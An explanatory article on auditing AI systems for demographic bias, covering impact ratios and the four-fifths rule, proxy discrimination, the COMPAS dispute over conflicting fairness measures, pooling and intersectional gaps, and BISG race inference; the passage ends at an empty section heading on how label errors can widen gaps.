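# Testing AI Outputs for Demographic Bias: Bias Audits, Proxy Discrimination, Feedback Loops and Representation Gaps

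## What fairness tests of AI outputs compare

Organisations use AI systems to sort job applicants, approve loans, pick patients for extra care, direct police patrols, and produce text and images on request. Fairness tests compare how often such a system selects members of different demographic groups, how it scores them, how often it misjudges them and how it depicts them. A structured comparison is called a bias audit. The auditor may be the developer, the organisation that uses the system, a regulator, or an outsider with no more access than any other user.

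A small example supplies most of the vocabulary. One hundred men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. (The figures come from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study of the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools.) Sex is the protected characteristic here, meaning a trait, like race, age or disability, on which the law restricts differences in treatment. The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome, so it is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio:

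$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{40/100}{50/100} = \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8$$

Men, as the most selected group, have a ratio of 1 by construction.

American auditors usually judge this number by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact is a shortfall in a group's selection rate large enough, and certain enough, to call for justification. The tool in the example passes with a ratio of exactly 0.8. If it had advanced 39 women, a change in just one of its 200 decisions, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

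The ratio also doesn't depend on how many people applied. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, but one more successful woman would close the gap. Auditors therefore add a significance test, which measures how easily chance could have produced the gap. Even a large, statistically significant gap may be justified if the employer can show that the tool measures something the job requires.

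### Three things called a proxy

The tool's developer might say that the model never receives an applicant's sex or race. That may be true without explaining the gap. Understanding why requires distinguishing three things that people in this field call a "proxy".

A demographic proxy is a signal an auditor uses in place of group membership. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés and used names to suggest race. They took the names from the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, keeping those most distinctive of Black or white children. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of a person with that name. They discarded Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not identify them as Black names, even though they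 were distinctively Black in the birth records.

A proxy input, such as a home address, is a piece of data a model uses that carries information about a protected characteristic. Bertrand and Mullainathan also gave their fictitious applicants random addresses, and found that living in a wealthier, better-educated or whiter neighbourhood raised the chance of a callback. Random assignment kept address and race unrelated in the experiment, but they are closely related in a segregated city. A model that learned the same preference from past callbacks would therefore also produce a racial gap there.

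In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 white applicants live north of a river and 20 live south of it, while 20 of 100 Black applicants live north and 80 live south. A tool with no access to race advances 50% of applicants from the north and 20% of those from the south. It therefore advances 40 + 4 = 44 white applicants and 10 + 16 = 26 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.59. That ratio is well below four-fifths, even though applicants from the same side of the river have the same chance whatever their race.

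A proxy target is a measurable outcome that developers train a model to predict in place of the outcome they care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The system was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients, so the system gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

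Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of a group that results from proxy inputs or proxy targets, with or without intent. Deleting race or sex from the inputs does not prevent either form. The address still separates the groups, and a perfectly accurate forecast of cost is still a poor guide to need, whichever inputs produced it. Deletion can also make discrimination harder to detect, because if nobody keeps the information, an auditor cannot compute selection rates by group and has to use demographic proxies instead.

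Two further faults concern the data around a system more than any single decision. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data that its developers later use to train or judge it. For example, a lender that turns down most applicants from one district never finds out how many of them would have repaid, so it has little evidence for correcting the model's errors when it builds the next one.

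A representation gap is a difference between a group's share of some data or outputs and its share in a stated benchmark. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which image searches for "CEO" returned few women. The size of that gap depends on whether the benchmark is women's share of actual chief executives or of the population, so an auditor has to say which.

### Where the practice comes from

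The four-fifths rule, which auditors now apply to AI tools, comes from guidelines published in 1978. On 25 August that year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice issued common rules for hiring tests and other selection procedures, titled *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, which broadly means producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The Guidelines don't cover age or disability.

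The four-fifths threshold was flexible from the start. Under the codified text, which still uses four-fifths (EEOC, 2024), a rate below that fraction of the highest group's rate is "generally" evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above it generally is not. A ratio of exactly 0.8, as in the opening example, falls under neither clause. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual. If an employer has kept no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact from a group's low share of the job compared with its share of the relevant labour market, which amounts to using a representation gap as evidence.

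The federal government's personnel office removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations (OPM, 2026) after a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional. The EEOC also plans to rescind them, and its regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. However, the Guidelines' arithmetic is used well beyond them. New York City requires audits to report impact ratios, though it sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. Gerchick and colleagues write that the four-fifths rule has widely influenced how auditors examine hiring algorithms, but note that the EEOC itself called it "merely a rule of thumb".

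A separate tradition grew out of field experiments. Head and Metaxa recount in *AI Auditing* that activists began visiting housing providers in the 1940s to see whether people of colour got the same treatment as white people. Social scientists later sent pairs of trained actors to apply for jobs. But the actors never matched perfectly, and they knew what the experiment was for, which could affect how they behaved in an interview. In correspondence studies, researchers instead send employers matched fictitious applications and count the replies. British researchers were doing this by about 1970.

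Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known American version. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Because no employer saw the same résumé twice, the matching was across the whole sample of 4,870, in which any given résumé sometimes carried a Black name and sometimes a white one.

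Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

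The study has limits that also apply to its successors. It measured callbacks rather than hiring, and some employers may not have noticed the names. Black applicants with distinctive names may also fare differently from other Black applicants. The names could also have signalled social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this explanation by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who had chosen it, and found little relationship.

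Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise with enough applications to examine individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 firms, covering up to 125 jobs per firm in different counties. Each job received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

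Employers varied widely around that average. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A fairness test that pools many employers, or many uses of one tool, can miss discrimination in the same way.

The four-fifths rule also fits this kind of evidence poorly. The 2.1-point gap gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.92, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. But the researchers assigned the names at random, so the names caused the gap. Under US law, treating people differently because of their perceived race is disparate treatment. The four-fifths rule is used for disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

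### Recorded decisions and constructed cases

Auditors of AI systems have adopted both methods. They can compare across groups the decisions a system has already made about real people, as under the Guidelines, or test the system with constructed cases, as in a correspondence study.

Recorded decisions show what happened to the people the system was actually used on, and they reflect all the ways it can treat groups differently, including through proxy inputs. They are much weaker evidence of causes. If fewer women advance, the tool may be marking women down, the women who applied may have had less experience, or the tool may be rewarding something irrelevant to the job. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the gap they found to its source because they had the system's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Few outside researchers get this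 kind of access, because companies usually keep such systems proprietary.

To probe a system, an auditor only has to be able to submit cases and read the answers. In a paired test, the auditor submits two cases that are identical except for one identity cue, usually a name, and compares the outputs. The method suits language models better than employers, because an auditor can submit the same résumé twice in separate queries without arousing suspicion. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 such pairs and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names.

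Because the résumés in each pair differ only in the name, a consistent gap in results must come from the name. The gap was measured on those résumés, under that prompt, with no recruiter making the final choice, so it doesn't measure how many real applicants a tool built on the same model would turn away.

Paired tests and comparisons of selection rates can give opposite answers about the same system. If an auditor tests the tool that prefers applicants from north of the river, using pairs with the same address and different names, the test will find no gap because the tool ignores names. Yet the selection rates in the tool's decision records have a ratio of 0.59. Conversely, a tool that marks down Black names may still produce equal selection rates if the Black applicants in the pool are better qualified, and only a paired test would reveal the penalty. An auditor with access to both kinds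 of evidence should therefore use both.

### The order of an auditor's work

Whichever method an auditor starts with, the work follows roughly the same order. For the tool in the opening example it would go like this:

1. Choose the decision, the groups and the measure. Here they are advancing to the next stage, men and women, and the selection rate. Final job offers might give a different picture.
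2. Establish who belongs to which group, from records where they exist and from demographic proxies where they do not.
3. Test whether the gap is real and large enough to matter. With only 100 applicants on each side, chance could plausibly produce a difference of ten points.
4. Look for the cause. Submit paired applications, search for proxy inputs, and ask what outcome the developers trained the tool to predict. Find out as well whether earlier decisions shaped the training data and whether women are scarce in it.
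5. Decide what to do. The employer may be able to justify the gap, or there may be a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.
6. After any change, run the same comparison again on new applicants.

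## Choosing the decision, the comparison groups and the measure

An auditor makes several choices before calculating anything, and each can change the result. The same hiring tool may pass or fail depending on whether the auditor examines its scores or the interviews that follow, which applicants they include, and what kind of inequality they measure.

### Output, stage and pool

AI systems produce scores, rankings, yes-or-no decisions and free text. Yes-or-no decisions are the easiest to audit because the auditor can calculate each group's selection rate directly. A ranking has a selection rate only after somebody decides how far down the list to read. If a recruiter opens the first 20 applications, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who rank in the top 20. For free text, the auditor has to define a favourable outcome, such as a generated reference letter calling the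 candidate a leader.

To turn scores into pass rates, an auditor needs a cut-off, which may differ from the one the employer uses. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, a ratio of 0.33. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticise both this measure and the comparison of mean scores in an earlier draft of the rule because they miss differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores.

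Vendors and their clients can also use different cut-offs. When the hiring-tool vendor pymetrics published its own results, it counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that some clients split the recommended applicants into two tiers. If an employer interviews only the top tier, an audit at 0.5 doesn't measure who gets an interview.

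The choice of stage matters because the ratios from successive stages multiply. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.83. Interviewers then make offers to 30 of the 60 men and 21 of the 50 women, a ratio of 0.84. Each stage clears the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.70, which an audit of the tool alone would not reveal. US law nevertheless encourages auditors to test single stages, because plaintiffs in disparate impact cases must generally identify "a particular employment practice" that causes the disparity. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that an algorithm fits that description better than the separate judgements of thousands of managers.

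The auditor must also decide who to include in the audit. If an online assessment is hard to complete with a screen reader, many blind applicants may give up before they get a score. An audit that counts only scored applicants will miss them, so it may show no gap even though the assessment excluded them.

### Measures of selection and error

A selection rate doesn't show whether the decisions were right, so an auditor also needs to know what happened to people afterwards. The best-known comparison of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 with public records of new arrests within two years. It counts scores of 5 and above as "higher risk".

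| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

All the common fairness measures come from a table like this one:

- Selection-rate parity, also called demographic or statistical parity, means that the system selects the same share of each group. Here selection is unwelcome. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk.
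- The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags anyway. Among defendants with no new arrest, it was 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%).
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.
- Calibration means that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. For a yes-or-no label, the nearest equivalent is an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

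Selection-rate parity protects access to jobs, loans and places. An auditor can check it without outcome data and without trusting an employer's past judgements of merit. But it can mislead when the groups differ in what the system is meant to detect. A good test for a disease that mostly affects older people should flag a larger share of them than of younger people. Equal rates can also hide careless selection. An employer could choose the best-qualified men, pick the same share of women at random, and still report an impact ratio of 1.

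Equal error rates protect individuals from bearing more than their share of the system's mistakes. A defendant who will not reoffend should be equally likely to be labeled "higher risk" whatever their race. But calculating error rates requires a record of outcomes, which can be incomplete or biased. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they can't calculate a false negative rate for hiring. The COMPAS data record arrests, which depend on policing as well as on offending. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalancing the data appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

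Error rates also depend on who is in the pool being assessed. Suppose 100 members of a group would not reoffend and a tool flags 40 of them, for a false positive rate of 40%. Police then start arresting another 100 people from the group who pose almost no risk, and the tool flags none of them. The rate falls to 20%, although the tool still wrongly flags the same 40 people.

Calibration makes a score mean the same thing in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But calibration guarantees little to individuals. If 50% of one group and 30% of another default on loans, a lender could score every member of the first group 0.5 and every member of the second 0.3. These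 scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 0.4 the lender would turn away everyone in the first group, including the half who would have repaid. A score can also be perfectly calibrated to a poor proxy target, such as health spending.

The choice of measure depends on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, because the harm lies in missing someone. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention, because each false positive is someone held who would not have offended. It suggests calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold.

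### The COMPAS dispute and the conflict between measures

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, citing differences in error rates between Black and white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that the score was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica replied that this was how a judge would see the numbers, and that they looked very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals.

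Both sides had their figures broadly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gaps in error rates followed from the similar PPVs, because the two groups had different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here a new arrest. It was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The measures are tied together by an equation:

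$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, *p* the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate. The equation holds for any yes-or-no classification, because deriving it only requires counting the same people in two ways.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The first group has a base rate of 0.5, so 500 people have the outcome and the tool flags 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag 100 of the 500 people without the outcome, an FPR of 0.20. The second group has a base rate of 0.3, so the tool flags 240 of the 300 people with the outcome and 60 of the 700 without it, an FPR of about 0.086. Although the PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, a person without the outcome is more than twice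 as likely to be flagged in the first group.

Changing the cut-off doesn't remove the problem. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, together with equal average scores across groups both for people with the outcome and for people without it. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. A few lines of algebra show why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If people with the outcome have an average score of *x* and people without it have an average of *y*, then

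$$px + (1-p)y = p, \quad \text{so} \quad y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means that everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace such conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also show that adding more measures can't settle the matter, because a system can satisfy any finite checklist while another difference between the groups remains.

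Because of this conflict, a gap in error rates doesn't by itself show that a tool uses its information badly when base rates differ. Equal PPVs don't show that the tool is fair either, because unequal policing may have produced part of the difference in base rates, and somebody still has to decide who should bear the errors. That decision may depend on what a "higher risk" label leads to. Chouldechova's analysis concerns labels that bring stricter penalties, but she notes that some risk scores direct people to services, where a false positive may do good.

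The COMPAS data also contain a mistake in the choice of pool. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years, unless they had been rearrested. It therefore wrongly kept 998 people with new arrests, which raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and inflated the PPV. The error barely affected the false negative rates and did not change the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people without a new arrest.

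### How often the conflict matters in practice

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few auditors require it. In the worked example, if the developer raises the first group's PPV to 0.85 and accepts an FNR of 0.25, that group's FPR falls from 0.20 to 0.13. The two groups are then within five percentage points of each other on all three measures, even though their base rates differ by 20 points.

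In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could be selected in a way that kept FPR, FNR and PPV nearly equal across groups without lowering the PPV further. They used five real datasets covering school exams, loans, diabetes, and American incomes and commutes, and found such a selection for 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. More selections were possible when base rates were near 50%. Some existed for long commutes in the US, where rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, but none existed for a German exam in Ukraine, where rates were 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones.

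This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because Bell and colleagues chose people using their actual outcomes, which a model has to predict. They showed that near-equality is mathematically possible, but not how to find a model that achieves it. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved that as the tolerance shrinks, the conditions can hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

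Methods that developers can use tend to replace one trade-off with another. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that a calibrated classifier can equalise only one kind of error between groups. Even then, it does no better than an existing classifier with some of its predictions randomised, so randomly chosen people get less accurate predictions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) keeps the COMPAS score calibrated while equalising the error rates of the labels built from it. By Chouldechova's equation, those labels must then have unequal PPVs. Developers can instead keep the PPVs equal and minimise the error gaps, which, according to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), often reduces accuracy only slightly.

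The trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a separate matter, and it may be small. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) made models fairer in several settings where agencies had limited help to give, and found negligible losses in accuracy. According to Bell and colleagues, they equalised false negative rates while preserving PPV, and did not try to equalise every measure at once.

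An auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the results, then report the other measures and the base rates alongside it. Reporting only one measure can make a trade-off look like an improvement.

### Gaps that disappear in the total

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse work, and another 100 of each apply for jobs in finance. One tool screens them all:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
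|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs, against women in the warehouse and against men in finance, but the gaps cancel out when the results for both jobs are combined. A woman the tool rejects for the warehouse gains nothing when it selects another woman for finance. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, gives a similar example in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in the vendor's real decisions.

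Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool advances 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, with the same rates for men and women. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the warehouse while 20 men and 80 women apply to finance, it advances 52 men and 28 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, entirely because more women than men applied for the job with the lower advancement rate.

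For these reasons an auditor should start by analyzing each job separately, and should do the same for locations or model versions wherever the decisions may follow different patterns. Pooled figures are still useful for spotting a small gap that runs in the same direction everywhere, but only after the auditor has checked that the direction is consistent.

### Intersectional groups

Combining groups of people can hide gaps, just as combining jobs can. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool advances 20 Black women, 60 Black men, 60 white women and 20 white men. It advances 80 of 200 applicants whether you count Black applicants, white applicants, women or men. The impact ratios for race and for sex are therefore both 1, even though Black women advance at a third of the rate of Black men.

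Groups that combine two or more characteristics, such as Black women or white men over 60, are called intersectional. New York City's bias audits must report figures for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five racial groups, three age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability make 60 combinations. With 1,200 applicants, the average group has 20 members, and many will have far fewer. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives this shortage of data as the reason auditors can't simply treat every combination as an ordinary group.

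A very small group can also distort every other group's impact ratio. If a group has three members and all three advance, it becomes the most selected group, with a selection rate of 1. Every group with a rate below 0.8 then falls short of the four-fifths threshold. An auditor can avoid this by setting a minimum size for the comparison group or by comparing each group with everyone outside it, but must report which method they used, because the ratios will differ.

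Dividing groups into intersections can also worsen the conflict between fairness measures. A group's base rate is an average over its members, so a minority with a base rate of 30% might have a rate of 20% among women and 40% among men. Bell and colleagues show that the largest difference in base rates can only stay the same or grow when an auditor divides groups further. A larger difference makes it harder to equalise error rates and PPV together.

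Auditors limit how finely they divide the data. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of characteristics to combine, and attaches a confidence interval to each result. A minimum size excludes results that are mostly noise, but it also removes the smallest minorities from the audit. The auditor should list those groups as untested so that nobody mistakes their absence for a finding of no bias.

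## Assigning people to groups when race or sex is not recorded

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and many organisations don't record this. The US tax authority doesn't collect taxpayers' race, and American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask for it when someone applies for a car loan or a credit card. The auditor then has to get group labels some other way, and errors in those labels can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

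### Four sources of labels

The usual benchmark is self-report, in which people state their own race or sex on a form. US law requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race, and North Carolina and Florida record it in their voter files, so researchers often use mortgage and voter data to check the other methods. But self-reports are often incomplete. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that US health plans lack race data for most of their members, partly because it is costly to collect and partly because people fear discrimination if they answer. Missing answers also weaken New York's hiring audits, because leaving out people who decline to answer biases the comparison if they fare differently from those who answer.

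An auditor may instead link an organisation's records to another dataset with self-reports, such as a voter file. This requires an identifier that appears in both datasets, and legal permission to use it. A trusted third party can do the matching and return only group totals, so a lender or insurer never sees any individual's race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, cite British government work on such "data intermediaries" and consider them more reliable than inference in many cases.

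Observers can also judge group membership from a name, a photograph or a meeting, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's respondents in Chicago did with names. These judgements may not match how people describe themselves. But in a test of whether a recruiter discriminates, the observer's judgement may be the better label, because the recruiter also reacts to perceived race or sex.

The fourth option is to infer group membership from demographic proxies, usually names and addresses. (Paired tests instead show names to the system as cues.) For sex, an auditor can look up how often each first name belongs to women. This works badly for names that both men and women use, like Robin, and can't identify non-binary people. For race, the standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and financial regulators, insurers and political scientists have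 since adopted it.

### What the law lets an auditor collect

The US restriction on lenders comes from rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also prohibits them from discriminating by race. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), lenders may still invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily if they use the answers only to check compliance and the answers don't affect the decision.

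The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had no records of borrowers' race, so it relied on BISG in the investigation that led to a $98 million settlement with the car-loan company Ally in 2013. Republican staff of a congressional committee called the Bureau's analysis "junk science". Colorado's insurance regulator nevertheless proposed in 2023 that life insurers infer applicants' race every year and test approvals and premiums for disparities. In 2024 New York's regulator told insurers that they may infer protected characteristics by accepted statistical methods, and that it doesn't expect them to collect more data for the purpose.

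European law restricts the use of sensitive data but makes an exception for bias testing. Data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, process these data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, widened this exception by adding Article 4a.

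As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of personal data when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, may do so too if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". In January the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test, as the National Law Review reported, and legislators kept it.

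The safeguards are demanding. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists them:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- The organisation controls and documents access, and gives no other party the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.
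- It records why the processing was strictly necessary.

The ban on sharing may make it hard to give an outside auditor the individual labels. Article 4a also doesn't require organisations to test for bias, so one that prefers not to know can collect no labels without breaching it.

### How BISG and BIFSG work

BISG starts from the racial make-up of a surname and adjusts it for the person's address. The US Census Bureau publishes the make-up of every surname that appears at least 100 times in its returns, along with population counts for small areas. The probability that a person belongs to race *r* is

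$$\text{probability of race } r=\frac{s_r \times a_r}{\sum_k s_k \times a_k}$$

Here *s*ᵣ is the share of people with the person's surname who belong to race *r*, and *a*ᵣ is the share of members of that race who live in the person's area. The denominator adds the same product for every race so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. The area is home to 0.03% of all Black residents of the country and 0.01% of all white residents. Then

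$$P(\text{Black})=\frac{0.5 \times 0.0003}{0.5 \times 0.0003+0.5 \times 0.0001}=0.75$$

The probability can be 0.75 even when most people in the area are white. In a country with 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, the area would have 12,000 Black residents and 20,000 white ones. The surname raises the probability because, with equal numbers of Black and white holders, it is five times as common per head among Black people.

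Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) extends the method to first names by multiplying each of these products by the share of people of that race who have the person's first name. If the name is four times as common among white people as among Black people, the odds that the person is Black fall from 3:1 to 3:4, and the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.43.

Multiplying these terms is valid only if surname, first name and address are independent within each racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that if someone is white, learning that their surname is Smith should reveal nothing more about where they live. That seems reasonable, but the census groups people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese descent as "Asian". Learning that an Asian person's surname is Gupta makes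 it more likely that they live in the eastern US and have a higher income. Relatives who share a surname and live near one another also break the assumption.

The census figures must also represent the people in the audit. Loan applicants aren't a random sample of their neighbourhood, and estimates for people with rare surnames are based on little more than their address.

Xin and colleagues ran BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters and labelled each with their most probable race. The labels were right for 81% of voters overall, but their counts show large differences between groups:

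| Self-reported group | Voters | Correctly labelled | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |

Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 74% for Black voters, which is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. An auditor also needs the 65% in the table, which is the share of Black voters who were labelled Black, because it means about a third of Black voters are missing from that group.

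### How label errors shrink a gap

Take two groups of equal size, with true selection rates of 50% and 40%, and labels that are right 80% of the time. If the errors have nothing to do with selection, the people labelled as the first group are a mixture of 80% first-group members and 20% second-group members:

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 48\%$$

The rate for the second label is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, and the impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.875. The same labeling errors can reverse the result of an audit. True rates of 40% and 30% give a ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, but the auditor would measure 38% and 32%, a ratio of 0.84.

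Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive a general version for people in a single area:

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap} \times (1-e_1-e_2)$$

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of wrongly labelled people under each label. In the example, 10 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 6. An auditor who knew the error rates could divide by 0.6 and recover the true gap. The formula relies on a condition, though: among people of the same race in the same area, those with different names must have the same chance of the outcome. And it says nothing about what happens when the auditor pools areas where outcomes differ.

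### How label errors can widen it

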